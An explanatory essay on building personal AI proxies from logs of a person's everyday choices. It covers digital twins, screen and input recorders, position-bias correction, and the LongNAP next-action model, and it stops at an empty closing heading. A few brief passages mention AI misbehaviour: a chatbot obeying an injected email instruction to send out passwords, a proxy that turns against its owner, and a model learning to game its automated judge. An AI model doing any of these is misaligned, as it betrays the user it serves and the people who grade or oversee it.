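# Recording a person's everyday choices to train a personal AI proxy

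## What a personal AI proxy is and what counts as a recorded choice

A personal AI proxy is a model that learns to decide or speak as a particular person, the principal, would, and acts on that person's behalf. Few people have written enough emails and essays for a proxy to learn from their writing. It might also learn from a record of how the principal responds to what reaches them every day, such as which posts they open or skip, how far they read, and which messages they answer.

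The LessWrong post *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* describes a small test for proxies of people who are not prolific writers. Someone scrolls through ten posts on a social network, opens two and passes over the rest. The model is given the ten posts, from a session that was not in its training data, and has to predict which two the person opened. The LessWrong post also suggests a version with a technical paper, where the model has to predict which sections the person will read and which concepts they will look up. For that version, the model would have to learn from the record what the person already knows as well as their taste.

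A model that predicts "skip" for all ten posts gets eight right without having learned anything about anyone. If the model must name exactly two posts, random guessing finds the right pair about once in 45 sessions, because there are 45 possible pairs. A model that has learned only what most people click on will easily beat random guessing, still with no information about this person. Only improvement over that model's score shows that a proxy has learned something about this person in particular.

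### Where the information about a person sits

Most current attempts at a proxy start from a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Many of these models also accept images, so a screenshot of a feed can serve as input.

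Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the principal's record, and changes the model's weights. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on fine-tuning alone has two drawbacks. Patterns stored in weights often fail to carry over to new situations, and storing a new pattern there takes far more data than including examples in the model's prompt.

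The context window is all the text a model can take in at one time, including the instructions, the question and any background. Text in the window affects the answer immediately, without changing the model's weights. But the window is limited in size, and Shaikh's group warns that filling it indiscriminately adds noise, which can make predictions worse.

Retrieval is the usual way around that limit. The system keeps the person's history in an outside store, searches it for the few relevant entries, and copies those into the window. Before predicting the person's choices on the ten posts, it might look up what they did with the last dozen posts about elections. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey agents built on large language models (LLMs) in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*. They judge an outside store more flexible than memory in the weights, which often requires retraining to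 update, but add that long-term stores are prone to overload and stale content.

### Assistants, recommenders and survey twins

An assistant such as a general chatbot can use all of these techniques without being a proxy. It may remember that its user is a vegetarian who likes short answers, but it answers as itself. Xu and colleagues distinguish "user-adaptive" agents, which adjust their tone, manner and degree of independence to serve the person better, from "user-substituting" agents, which take on the person's profile as their own role and act from that person's point of view. If the person receives an awkward invitation, an assistant offers advice or a draft, while a proxy has to reply as the person would have, or not reply if they would have ignored it.

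The recommender behind a social feed comes closer because it predicts one person's responses from that person's history. X (formerly Twitter) publishes a description of its For You feed in which each post's score is a weighted sum, Σ *wᵢPᵢ*, where *Pᵢ* is the predicted probability that the user makes response *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that response. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen of these responses, including favoriting, replying, clicking, viewing a video, dwelling on a post, muting the author and reporting the post.

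A good recommender might do very well on the ten-post test, but it differs from a proxy in two ways. The platform sets the recommender's weights *wᵢ* for its own purposes, and the recommender selects what to show the user, while a proxy has to reproduce the user's decision about what is already shown. Because all ten posts have passed the recommender's filter, a proxy also has to find differences among items that the platform already rated as promising. The LessWrong author reports clicking on only a minority of what the feed shows, for reasons of taste that the recommender does not seem to pick up.

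Researchers use "digital twin" to mean something different, a model that predicts a person's answers to new questions from their earlier survey answers (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). These twins are meant to stand in for respondents in social science or market research. Much of this work uses *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions.

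How well digital twins match the people they copy depends heavily on how the match is measured. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, placed each person's full set of answers in a model's context window, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 that the same model reached with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the model captures differences between individuals, averaged about 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires, where a model can keep its average error low by staying close to what people in general would answer.

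Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did better with data from a long-running German household survey, reaching 78.8 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 in their best configuration. But they tested on held-out questions from the same survey, which is probably easier than Peng's task of predicting answers in new studies. A market researcher can often use a twin that gets individuals wrong if the group averages are about right, but a proxy that answers its principal's mail has to get that one person right.

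### The "Guardian Angels" proposal

*Guardian Angels*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2025, revised June 2026), makes the fullest argument for building a proxy. Gwern's guardian angel is a language model that emulates a single user's personality, values and preferences, instead of the helpful-assistant character that companies train into their chatbots. He also calls it a digital twin, but he wants it to do the person's work rather than fill in surveys. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when someone acting on another's behalf has interests of their own. Gwern proposes to reduce this problem by making the agent as nearly identical to the principal as possible.

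He thinks general chatbots are intelligent enough but still the wrong starting point. Companies finish their models by training them toward responses that people on average prefer, and he thinks this destroys much of the models' earlier range. He says GPT-3, from 2020, had a better grasp of "Gwern" than GPT-5.5 Pro has in 2026, although the newer model has had millions more tokens of his writing to learn from. Chatbots also do the minimum on any task whose result can't be graded automatically, so they write safe, conventional poems and make the smallest possible fix when corrected.

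His other complaints concern memory and security. Context windows cannot hold a lifetime of books and correspondence, and retrieval works poorly for material that nobody knows to search for. Because the weights stay fixed, a user's corrections are lost when the session ends. A chatbot that will serve anyone may also follow an instruction hidden in an email, even one to send out its user's passwords. Gwern speculates that a model of one specific person would treat such an instruction the way a person treats a phishing message, as text and not as an order.

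Much of this is the experience of one writer, who has an unusually large published corpus. In a thread about *Guardian Angels* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader attributed the style problem to AI companies having worked on code, and suggested that a company that worked on prose style might fix it without a twin. That fix would not address the forgetting or the hidden instructions.

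Gwern's remedy is to keep fine-tuning the model as new material arrives (dynamic evaluation), which he estimates would cost more than three times as much as ordinary use. The material is kept in an append-only log of commands, documents, statements by the principal, and questions and answers. The model also generates questions for the principal whenever it is uncertain and is trained on the replies. He values these questions more than passive lifelogging, which he expects to stop being informative fairly soon.

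He wants the proxy to do much more than predict clicks. It would screen incoming messages for fraud and manipulation, much as his great-aunt's daughter already does for his great-aunt, who stopped trusting herself to recognize phone scams and let her voicemail fill up on purpose. It would supervise large numbers of other AI agents and pass only the hard questions to the principal. It would also take part in politics on the principal's behalf, and a proxy trained on every member of Congress could simulate a debate within minutes. For himself, he wants one to three essays a day that he could publish without heavy revision, roughly a hundredfold increase. He insists that the system must amplify the principal instead of replacing them, stay free of anyone else's steering, and help the principal develop. He would run it on specially secured servers.

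This is still a design, with little evidence behind it. Gwern marks his confidence in it as "possible". His planned prototype would fine-tune a model of under 100 billion weights on about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and forum comments, but the essay includes no results from it.

### Copied values and loyalty

Gwern calls a guardian angel trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal". Readers objected to this claim more than to anything else. The first commenter in the Hacker News thread imagines a twin concluding that its owner is an inefficient version of itself who uses too many of its tokens.

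Many values refer to the person who holds them. Someone who wants recognition wants it for herself, and two people with the same ambition for the same post are rivals. A model trained to imitate a person learns to produce "I want this", but imitation does not guarantee that the "I" still refers to that person. Gwern also wants the proxy to produce the principal's output at higher quality, and a record of what the principal did cannot by itself supply the improvement. Making a copy more capable while keeping its values intact and directed at the right person is close to the general problem of aligning AI, which he says guardian angels cannot solve.

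His answer is frequent checking. The proxy asks when it is unsure, and its values only have to drift slowly enough not to matter within one human lifetime. This seems a good answer for mistakes the model can recognize as doubtful, but a weaker one for a model that confidently pursues the wrong person's interests, since it has no reason to ask. How much this matters depends on what the proxy is allowed to do. A disloyal proxy can do little harm if it only predicts which two posts someone will open, but a great deal if it holds their passwords and answers their mail.

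### Exposure, recorded choice and interaction log

A proxy that learns from everyday behavior needs a clear unit of data. An exposure is an item the person was shown, whether or not they responded to it. If an app loads forty posts and the person stops scrolling after ten, there are ten exposures. A recorded choice is a response to an exposure, such as opening, skipping, reading to the end or replying, together with the alternatives the person passed over. An interaction log is a time-ordered record of exposures and responses.

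A log can easily omit the alternatives a person didn't choose. Shaikh and colleagues write a log as a sequence of events *e₁, e₂, …, e_T*, where each event *eₜ* = (*aₜ*, *Iₜ*) pairs an action with an optional image of the screen. Their example is a person who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. The format works well for alarms, but in the ten-post session a skip is barely an action and appears only as scrolling and images of the posts that went by. Without the images, the log records the two opened posts but not the eight that were skipped.

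Autoplay is one of several cases that are hard to classify under these definitions. When a feed starts a video by itself, the video is an exposure, but its starting is not a response, because the person did nothing. Turning on the sound, stopping the video or scrolling away would be a response. Letting the video run to the end is ambiguous, so a careful log records that the app started playback and how long it lasted, but does not record a choice to watch. This matters because "video view" is among the engagements that X predicts, and a proxy trained on automatic views would learn the app's behavior along with the person's.

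A post left on screen does not count as an exposure while its reader is out of the room. The recorder that Shaikh and colleagues built keeps screenshots only when the user clicks, types or scrolls, so an absence leaves a gap between two events rather than what looks like a long stretch of reading. But someone reading a long article without touching the mouse leaves the same gap. Unless some other signal shows that the person was present, the gap should be recorded as "unknown".

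A link opened by mistake counts as a recorded choice because the person saw the item and tapped it, and the term covers actions regardless of intent. If the next entry is a return to the feed a second later, it indicates that the tap was a mistake. A log that stores only the tap can't distinguish a slip of the thumb from a tap followed by twenty minutes of close reading.

Saving an article and never reading it can involve several events. The save is a response to the original exposure. If the person later opens the reading list and picks something else while the article is visible, that counts as a new exposure and a new skip. If the person never opens the list again, the log contains one save and no decision against reading.

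## How a person's responses to content are recorded

The recording tool mostly determines whether a log includes the posts a person skipped as well as those they opened. Most recorders that people can install today are designed to help them find something again or to let an assistant pick up where they left off. For those purposes, a log only needs to include what the person opened, such as an article they read on Tuesday. Training a proxy also requires a record of the thirty headlines they scrolled past before reaching that article.

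### Screenshots and screen video

A screenshot records whatever was visible, in almost any app, without help from the company that made the app. It shows the posts a person passed over, at the size and in the order they appeared, along with the photographs and like counts that may have influenced the decision. But because a screenshot is only an image, a program has to work out afterwards how many posts it contains, who wrote them, and where each begins and ends.

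A recorder that captures frames too slowly misses posts when a person scrolls fast. Suppose someone scrolls past ten posts in twenty seconds on a phone that shows one or two posts at a time. Recording one frame every five seconds produces four or five frames and misses several posts. Recording four frames a second produces eighty, which probably include every post, but most are near-duplicates.

The best-known consumer tool of this kind is Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen and lets the owner search them by description. Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a technical page written before the launch, gives the interval between snapshots as five seconds, but Recall takes a new one only if the screen has changed. If the screen stays the same for a long time, Recall therefore saves a single snapshot, which doesn't show whether anyone was there reading.

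According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall stores encrypted snapshots on the computer but saves no audio or continuous video. It leaves out private browsing windows, copy-protected video, and any app or website the owner puts on a list. A filter, on by default, is meant to exclude passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. These precautions are sensible, but they leave gaps in the record. A model trained on the snapshots could easily treat an evening of private browsing as an evening away from the computer, unless the log marks the gap. Windows also deletes the oldest snapshots once they fill the space set aside for them, so a record covering years would need a copy somewhere else.

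GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) reports that Microsoft released Recall in April 2025 as an opt-in feature for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a special AI chip. Microsoft's help page still labeled it a preview in July 2026. Most Windows users could not use Recall to make this kind of record, because fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs can run it, according to a GeekWire figure repeated by the small news site The BL:UF in *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

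In October 2026 Microsoft was also testing a much more limited app with the working name Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. It offers a similar search, but users add items by hand and the app takes no automatic screenshots. That may suit people who dislike Recall, but the saved items would make poor training data for a proxy because they would include only what a person cared enough to save.

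Rewind, an early independent recorder for the Mac, changed its name to Limitless, and its screen capture ended after Meta bought the company in December 2025. Screenpipe, an open-source alternative, continuously records the screen and sound and processes both on the owner's machine. Of these tools, it comes closest to what a proxy needs because the owner doesn't have to decide what is worth keeping before it records.

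### Mouse and keyboard events

A log of mouse and keyboard events takes up little space and records the exact time of each click, scroll and keystroke. It also distinguishes the person's actions from things the app did by itself, such as starting a video. But the position of a click can't be interpreted without knowing what was on the screen there.

Operating systems' accessibility features partly solve this problem. They expose the names of buttons, windows and text fields so that software for blind users can read them aloud, and a recorder can use the same names to log "clicked Reply" instead of a pair of coordinates.

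OpenAI tried both approaches in 2026. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an experimental, screenshot-based feature for Codex, the company's coding agent. Background agents read selected frames, the text extracted from them, the times and the local file paths, and wrote summaries that Codex could consult later. While running, Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours. In August, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT app for the Mac. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, the new feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, but takes no screenshots. The events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers turn them into plain-text memories, which remain on the Mac until the user deletes them.

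Computer History is off by default. At launch, OpenAI offered it to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* calls it "its own little keylogger". That is a fair description of the method, although the feature produces summaries rather than a list of keystrokes.

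A test by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), illustrates what such a log can recover. The reviewer had seen a post on the social network Xiaohongshu about an interesting pen holder and closed the window without saving the post. When the reviewer later asked for the shop's name, ChatGPT used Computer History, which had kept no copy of the post, to find roughly when the reviewer had been on Xiaohongshu. It then searched Chrome's local history for the page and reopened the post to read the name.

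This works as long as the post is still there and hasn't changed. If its author deletes it, the entry in the browser's history links to a missing page, and if its author edits it, the entry links to a version the reviewer never saw. Posts that the reviewer scrolled past without opening would usually have no entry of their own, so they couldn't be recovered this way.

The same reviewer asked what they had been doing before their lunch break. ChatGPT found no activity between about 12:01 and 12:48, assumed this was lunch, and then reconstructed how far an article draft had progressed by noon. The question's mention of a lunch break made the guess easy, and without it the gap would have been as ambiguous as any other.

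Both OpenAI features also delete the raw material soon after summarizing it. A summary such as "compared pen holders in the morning" may be all an assistant needs, but it leaves out the pen holders the person rejected, and a better model can't recover them later.

### Browser extensions, network logs and platform exports

A browser extension can read the structure of a web page. It can find where each post begins and ends, copy the post's text and identifier, and record when the post entered and left the visible part of the window. This is close to ideal for the ten-post test, since an extension can explicitly record a skip, such as a post that was on screen for 1.8 seconds and that the person didn't open. However, an extension works only in the browser, so it can't record the large share of social media use that takes place in phone apps, and a redesign of the website can suddenly break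 it.

A network log covers every app on a device but usually gives much less detail. Because most connections are encrypted, a log kept at the home router typically shows only which service the device contacted, when, and how much data moved. Someone who controls the device can sometimes decrypt the traffic, though some apps will not connect when they detect this. Feeds load posts in advance, so even a decrypted log mixes posts that appeared on the screen with posts that never did.

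People can also request the data that platforms already hold about them, a right that privacy law guarantees in many places. These exports are especially useful because they include activity on the phone and can go back years before anyone thought of training a proxy. One user who requested data from Google and Apple received a download link from Google within half an hour, while Apple took three days. Much of the data consisted of login histories, timestamps and identifiers that meant little to a human reader.

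The larger weakness is that platforms mainly export what users did. A YouTube history from Google lists the videos a person watched but not the rows of thumbnails they chose from. The platform needs records of what it displayed to run its recommender, but a user's download seldom includes them in full. Exports are therefore a good source for what someone has read, bought or searched for over a decade, but they are weak as records of choices because they usually lack some or all of the alternatives.

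Researchers who want such records from many people often use data donation. Participants request their own exports, and a program on each participant's computer keeps only the fields the study needs. Participants can review the result before submitting it. This gives researchers real histories without the platform's cooperation, but people willing to complete all the steps probably differ from those who aren't. Donation is unnecessary for a proxy of one consenting person, but it becomes useful when developers want to start from a general model trained on many people.

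### NAPsack

Screen recordings and input events make up for each other's main weakness, so it makes sense to collect both. The combined data is far too bulky to train on directly, and few people would want to label their own activity by hand every day. NAPsack, an open-source recorder and labeling pipeline that Shaikh and colleagues released in 2026, labels it automatically.

NAPsack takes screenshots continuously and, where it can, records mouse clicks, mouse movements, scrolling and keystrokes. It then groups neighboring events of the same type into bursts, such as two clicks a fraction of a second apart or a run of typing. It keeps the screenshots from just before and just after each burst and drops the frames in which the person did nothing.

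Bursts can overlap, as when someone types while moving the mouse, so NAPsack merges all the events and remaining screenshots into one sequence ordered by time. It cuts the sequence into chunks of 60 frames, because models tend to lose track of details when they receive too many images at once. It sends each chunk to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model follows a few examples to combine one or more consecutive screenshots into an action and write a short caption, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar." A finished record contains a screenshot, its caption, and the input events that came before the next screenshot.

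To find out which of these steps help, one of the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions of ordinary computer use, and two researchers wrote 354 descriptions of what happened. They compared the captions from four versions of the pipeline with these descriptions. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored how closely each version's captions matched on 45 short sequences, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Two of the researchers also made 240 comparisons themselves, choosing the version that matched better.

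| Version | Judge score | Human win rate | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session captioned at once | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Split into 60-frame chunks | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Split, keeping only frames around interactions | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
| The same, with input events added | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

Splitting the recording made a large difference, and discarding about three quarters of the data did no measurable harm. Adding the input events helped most according to the human judges. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to short bursts of keyboard work, such as a single terminal command or a quick window switch, which screenshots alone tend to miss.

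The test was small, and all the sessions came from one person who helped build the system. A score of 0.70 also leaves room for errors that matter when recording choices. In one example, the person clicked a thumbnail in a video's "Key Moments" section, but the candidate description recorded a click on the timeline to skip forward. The sequence still scored 0.72 because most of the other actions were right. This error would be minor in a general account of someone's afternoon, but what the person clicked is the most important detail in a record of their choices.

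Keeping only the frames around an interaction is also riskier for feeds than for office work. Scrolling counts as an interaction, but if a person scrolls without pausing, NAPsack may treat the whole movement as one burst and keep only the frames at its two ends, losing the posts in between. Anyone adapting the pipeline to the ten-post test would benefit from saving extra frames during scrolling, even though they take up more storage.

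### The Screenomics recordings

Shaikh and colleagues applied NAPsack to Screenomics, an existing collection of about 170 million screenshots taken automatically from the phones of 257 adults during everyday use. They chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day and took their screenshots from the 28 days between March 16 and April 12, 2021, which came to 1.9 million screenshots and about 1,800 hours of screen time. NAPsack turned these into 359,219 labeled actions, which cover games, shopping, banking, messages and social media. The researchers used these labels to train LongNAP, a model that predicts a user's next actions.

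Phones in the Screenomics study recorded no taps or keystrokes, so the pipeline chose which frames to keep by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. The 0.70 score does not apply to these labels. The closest tested version scored 0.60, but it ran on a computer and used real input events to choose which frames to keep. Nobody checked the phone captions against people's own descriptions of what they had been doing, and the researchers warn that the labels can be noisy.

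The actions are also rather coarse for studying choices. Each caption covers about 15 seconds on average, and a person can easily scroll past ten posts in that time. A label such as "scrolled through the home feed" is accurate but records none of those ten decisions. Running a more detailed prompt on the screenshots could still recover some of them, which is a good reason to keep the images after captioning.

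Screenomics already has a month of each person's ordinary phone use across all their apps, which a newly installed recorder would need weeks to collect. However, its sample is less typical because it includes only people who used their phones every day.

### Recording one person in more detail

The ten-post test came with a plan for collecting data that, unlike NAPsack, keeps almost everything. The test's author used AI to write a Mac app that records the screen and films the user through the webcam, both at four frames a second, and stores mouse and keyboard input with matching timestamps. The files go to a cloud storage service. After about eight hours of recording, the app was producing roughly 1 GB an hour, and the author expected a year of recordings to take less than 10 TB and cost under $150. At that rate, even recording all 8,760 hours in a year would take less than 10 TB, but the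 bill keeps growing if the recordings are never deleted.

Screenomics covers 20 people for a month, while this plan would cover one person for as long as they can tolerate it. The planned record seems more useful for a proxy because it includes the input events that Screenomics lacks and enough frames to show every post in a quick scroll. The author intended to turn the recordings into a benchmark and test various methods on it. No results seem to have appeared, and eight hours are far too few to tell whether a model could learn someone's taste from this material.

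The webcam may be used for eye tracking. Eye-tracking software finds the eyes in each image and learns which eye positions correspond to which points on the screen, usually by having the user look at a series of dots. Specialized eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and can be very precise. An ordinary webcam is often off by several degrees, and by more if the user moves or the light changes. When the user sits 60 cm from the screen, an error of four degrees is about 4 cm on the screen. With that error, the software can still tell whether the user is looking at the top or bottom of a feed, but it could confuse neighboring posts.

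The camera's rate of four frames a second limits the method further. During reading, the eyes typically rest on each spot for about a quarter of a second, so the camera captures about one image per stop. It can't follow someone through a sentence, but it might show that they spent six seconds on a headline and never looked at the post below it.

A webcam is useful even when its gaze estimates are poor, because it shows whether anyone is sitting at the computer. That would explain many gaps in the input events, including one like the reviewer's lunch break. But someone at the computer may not be paying attention, and people can look straight at a post without taking it in. The camera also films anyone else who walks into the room.

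### Why ignored items belong in the log

A model trained only on the posts a person opens will learn mostly what the platform tends to show. Suppose a feed shows someone 240 posts about football and four about chess in one week, and they open twelve of the football posts and three of the chess posts. They opened 5 percent of the football posts and 75 percent of the chess posts, but the opened posts alone would make them look like a football fan. Calculating those rates requires a record of the posts they ignored.

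An ignored post is weaker evidence than an opened one, because the person may never have noticed it. People usually look at the top of a list first and often stop before the end. Items near the top therefore get more clicks than equally attractive items further down, an effect known as position bias.

Take two items in a list of ten. People notice the item in first place 90 percent of the time and click on it 9 percent of the time. They notice the item in tenth place only 30 percent of the time and click on it 6 percent of the time. Going by raw clicks, the first item is the more attractive. But a person has to notice an item before clicking on it, so

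P(click) = P(notice) × P(click, given notice).

Dividing the click rate by the rate of noticing gives 0.09 / 0.90 = 10 percent for the first item and 0.06 / 0.30 = 20 percent for the tenth. The tenth item was twice as popular as the first among people who noticed it, so ranking the two by raw clicks puts them in the wrong order.

Inverse propensity weighting counts each click in a log as one divided by its propensity, the probability that the person noticed the item in that position. If the propensity is 0.9 in first place and 0.3 in tenth, a click in first place counts as 1.11 clicks and a click in tenth place as 3.33. If each item appears 1,000 times, the first gets 90 clicks, which count as 100, and the tenth gets 60, which count as 200. Survey researchers similarly give extra weight to answers from groups that are hard to reach.

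For *N* showings of an item, the estimate of its appeal is

(1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ*/*pᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the person clicked on showing *i* and 0 if they didn't, and *pᵢ* is the probability that they noticed it. If the item's true click rate among people who notice it is *r*, the average value of *cᵢ* is *pᵢr*. Dividing by *pᵢ* leaves *r*, so the estimate is right on average. The ignored showings add nothing to the sum, but they are part of *N*, and without them the formula can't be used at all.

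The corrected figures are right on average but imprecise when there is little data. If each of the two items appears only 100 times, the standard errors are about 3 percentage points for the first item and 8 for the tenth, because the tenth item's estimate depends on so few heavily weighted clicks. About one time in ten, the corrected figures would still put the items in the wrong order. A single person hardly ever sees the same post a hundred times, so for a proxy the "items" have to be kinds of post, such as long articles about elections. Someone then has to decide which posts are of the same kind.

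A platform can estimate the probabilities of noticing by shuffling some of its lists at random and measuring how clicks on the same item change with its position. A person recording their own feed has less control, although a browser extension could reorder posts before the person sees them. Webcam gaze tracking offers another rough estimate. If the estimate for the tenth item is 30 percent but people actually notice it 60 percent of the time, its corrected rate falls from 20 percent to 10 and the two items tie.

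The standard version of the method also assumes that the chance of noticing an item depends only on its position. A person may notice a bright photograph in tenth place far more often than a line of text there, and the correction will then exaggerate the photograph's appeal. The method cannot correct for items the person had no chance of noticing, because those items have no clicks to weight.

Whether to apply the correction depends on what the model has to predict. In the ten-post test, the model sees the posts in the same order the person did. Position helps predict which two the person opened, so a model that ignored it would probably do worse. The correction becomes important when a proxy has to choose among items in a new arrangement, such as a pile of unread messages, where the person's old habit of clicking whatever was at the top does not help predict what they would pick.

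## How a model learns to predict one person's next choice

The most direct way to learn from an interaction log is to hide the later part and have a model guess it from the earlier part. Next action prediction is the task of predicting what a particular user will do next from their recent activity and history. At time *t*, the model receives the last *k* events and has to produce the next *h*:

(*e*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *e*ₜ) → (*ê*ₜ₊₁, …, *ê*ₜ₊ₕ),

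where the hats mark predictions. A person could do many different things next, so the model learns a probability distribution over possible continuations and draws one from it. After three snoozed alarms it might give a high probability to a fourth snooze, followed by dismissing the alarm and opening the phone.

Shaikh and colleagues used NAPsack to label a month of Screenomics phone recordings, and set *k* to 16 and *h* to 8. At about 15 seconds per label, their model uses roughly the last four minutes to predict the next two.

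Many choices have much older causes. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced 180 purchases and similar decisions by users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. More than 60 percent depended on something the person had seen or done more than three days earlier. The last 16 events can't include these causes, so a model also needs a way to use older events.

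### How LongNAP works

LongNAP, which Shaikh's group released in March 2026, searches a memory of the user's past. It starts from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model that accepts text and images. Each memory entry pairs past events with a reasoning trace, a short passage the model generated while making an earlier prediction.

The researchers illustrate the process with a scientist who has been browsing aimlessly, gets a notification, and reads the reviews of a paper she submitted. LongNAP first generates a trace about the present moment, such as "user may revise paper after viewing feedback". It uses this trace to search for older traces of her habits, and finds that she puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack, and tends to divide work among her coauthors. LongNAP then generates a second trace that takes these habits into account, and finally predicts eight actions. In the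 example, she checks her experiment results, opens Slack and messages her coauthors about the remaining tasks.

The search scores entries by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and then multiplies each score by *e*^(−0.5 × age in days). An entry from yesterday keeps 61 percent of its score and one from a week ago keeps 3 percent, so an old entry has to match far better than recent ones to be chosen. LongNAP keeps five of the ten best matches, choosing ones that aren't too similar to each other.

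Training doesn't require anyone to label good searches or good reasoning, because the log already contains what the user did next. For each moment in the log, LongNAP makes four complete attempts. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the judge that also scored NAPsack's captions, compares each attempt's eight predicted actions with the eight real ones and gives a score on the same scale from 0 to 1. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes LongNAP more likely to produce the text of the better attempts and less likely to produce that of the worse ones. That text includes the search query as well as the prediction, so LongNAP gradually learns what is worth looking up about this user. The second trace from the best attempt goes into the memory.

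Training runs through the log in chronological order, so the memory never contains anything from the future. Over time the search traces shrink to about ten tokens and start to resemble search engine queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". The second traces average about 85 tokens and often describe habits. They improve the predictions, but Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether these traces describe the user's actual reasons.

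The researchers retrained LongNAP for five users, changing one part of the method each time to see which parts matter. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the reasoning traces, to 0.32 without the search, and to 0.34 when the training data was in random order. One user's score rose slightly without the search, from 0.41 to 0.42, so the last few minutes seem to have been enough to predict that person's next choice.

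### LongNAP's results

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 users. They used the first two weeks of each person's data, about 9,100 actions, for training, the third week to choose the best version, and the fourth to test it. They compared LongNAP with Gemini 3.0 Flash and with the Qwen model that LongNAP starts from. Gemini and Qwen received the user's last 16 actions in a prompt, either alone or with similar past actions from the log. The researchers also compared LongNAP with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the logged actions directly. In addition to the judge's scores, two of the researchers made 300 comparisons, picking the prediction closer to what the user had done.

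| Method | Mean judge score | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79.0% |
| Gemini, with similar past actions | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| Gemini, recent actions only | 0.26 | 55.0% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Qwen, with similar past actions | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| Qwen, recent actions only | 0.18 | 33.0% |

LongNAP beat every other method for all 20 users, with individual scores from 0.30 to 0.46. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned much about the person. One of the two users at 0.46 used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.42 for that person without training on their log. Another user looked at houses during the day and switched between social media apps at night. For that user, Gemini scored 0.24 and LongNAP 0.39, so training on the log added much more.

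The researchers treat a prediction as well aligned with what the user did if it scores above 0.5. LongNAP's prediction met that threshold in 17.1 percent of cases, and at least one of 20 attempts met it in 36.3 percent. The right continuation is therefore often among those LongNAP is likely to generate, but a proxy has to pick one without being able to check it against what the person would have done.

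A proxy could reasonably act only when it is confident. Shaikh and colleagues measured confidence by how closely 20 predictions for the same moment agreed. Where agreement was highest, 25.9 percent of predictions passed, compared with 10.3 percent where it was low. Confidence is therefore useful to measure, but about three in four of the most confident predictions still failed.

The researchers also trained one model on ten users and tested it on five others, whose past it could use only through the memory. It averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the best version of Gemini, but only tied with Gemini for two of the five. A model trained on other people therefore helps a new user to some extent, but most of the improvement seems to require training on that user's own log.

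### What the judge's scores can and can't show

A score just above 0.5 means that the two sequences share most of their actions but differ in some details or in the order. In one example that scored 0.6, the model correctly predicted that the user would open a browser and examine the results of an experiment on a dashboard. It then predicted that the user would adjust a slider, but the user opened a particular chart and switched to another program.

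As with NAPsack's captions, a prediction can score high despite wrong clicks. In an example Shaikh and colleagues constructed to illustrate a score of 0.82, six of the eight actions match exactly. The other two are a click on India instead of Sri Lanka in a table of cricket standings and a click on the wrong chart. Those are two of the few places where the user picked one item from several similar ones, so a model could score very well while getting most recorded choices wrong.

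*AlignUSER* (2026), which simulates shoppers, uses a much stricter rule. A predicted click counts as correct only if it lands on the right product or button, and predicted text must match exactly. This is too strict for text, because a predicted search for "red shoes" is marked wrong if the shopper typed "shoes red", but it suits choices from a fixed list.

Gemini models labeled the screenshots, supplied the rewards during training, and judged the final test. LongNAP was therefore trained on the kind of grading used in the test, while the other methods were not. Human raters also ranked LongNAP first by a wide margin, which is reassuring. But they ranked supervised fine-tuning last, while the Gemini judge placed it slightly above both prompted versions of Qwen. Shaikh and colleagues warn that in longer training runs a model might learn to get higher scores from the judge without predicting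 any better.

The recordings date from March and April 2021, before ChatGPT was released and while the pandemic still shaped many people's days. The method could work equally well on current data, but the scores might differ. The models are also no longer recent. A stronger model with a good prompt might close some of the gap to LongNAP, though training LongNAP from a stronger model might widen it again. The scores were still improving when the researchers ran out of budget, so they think their figures may be an underestimate.

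### Scoring the ten-post test

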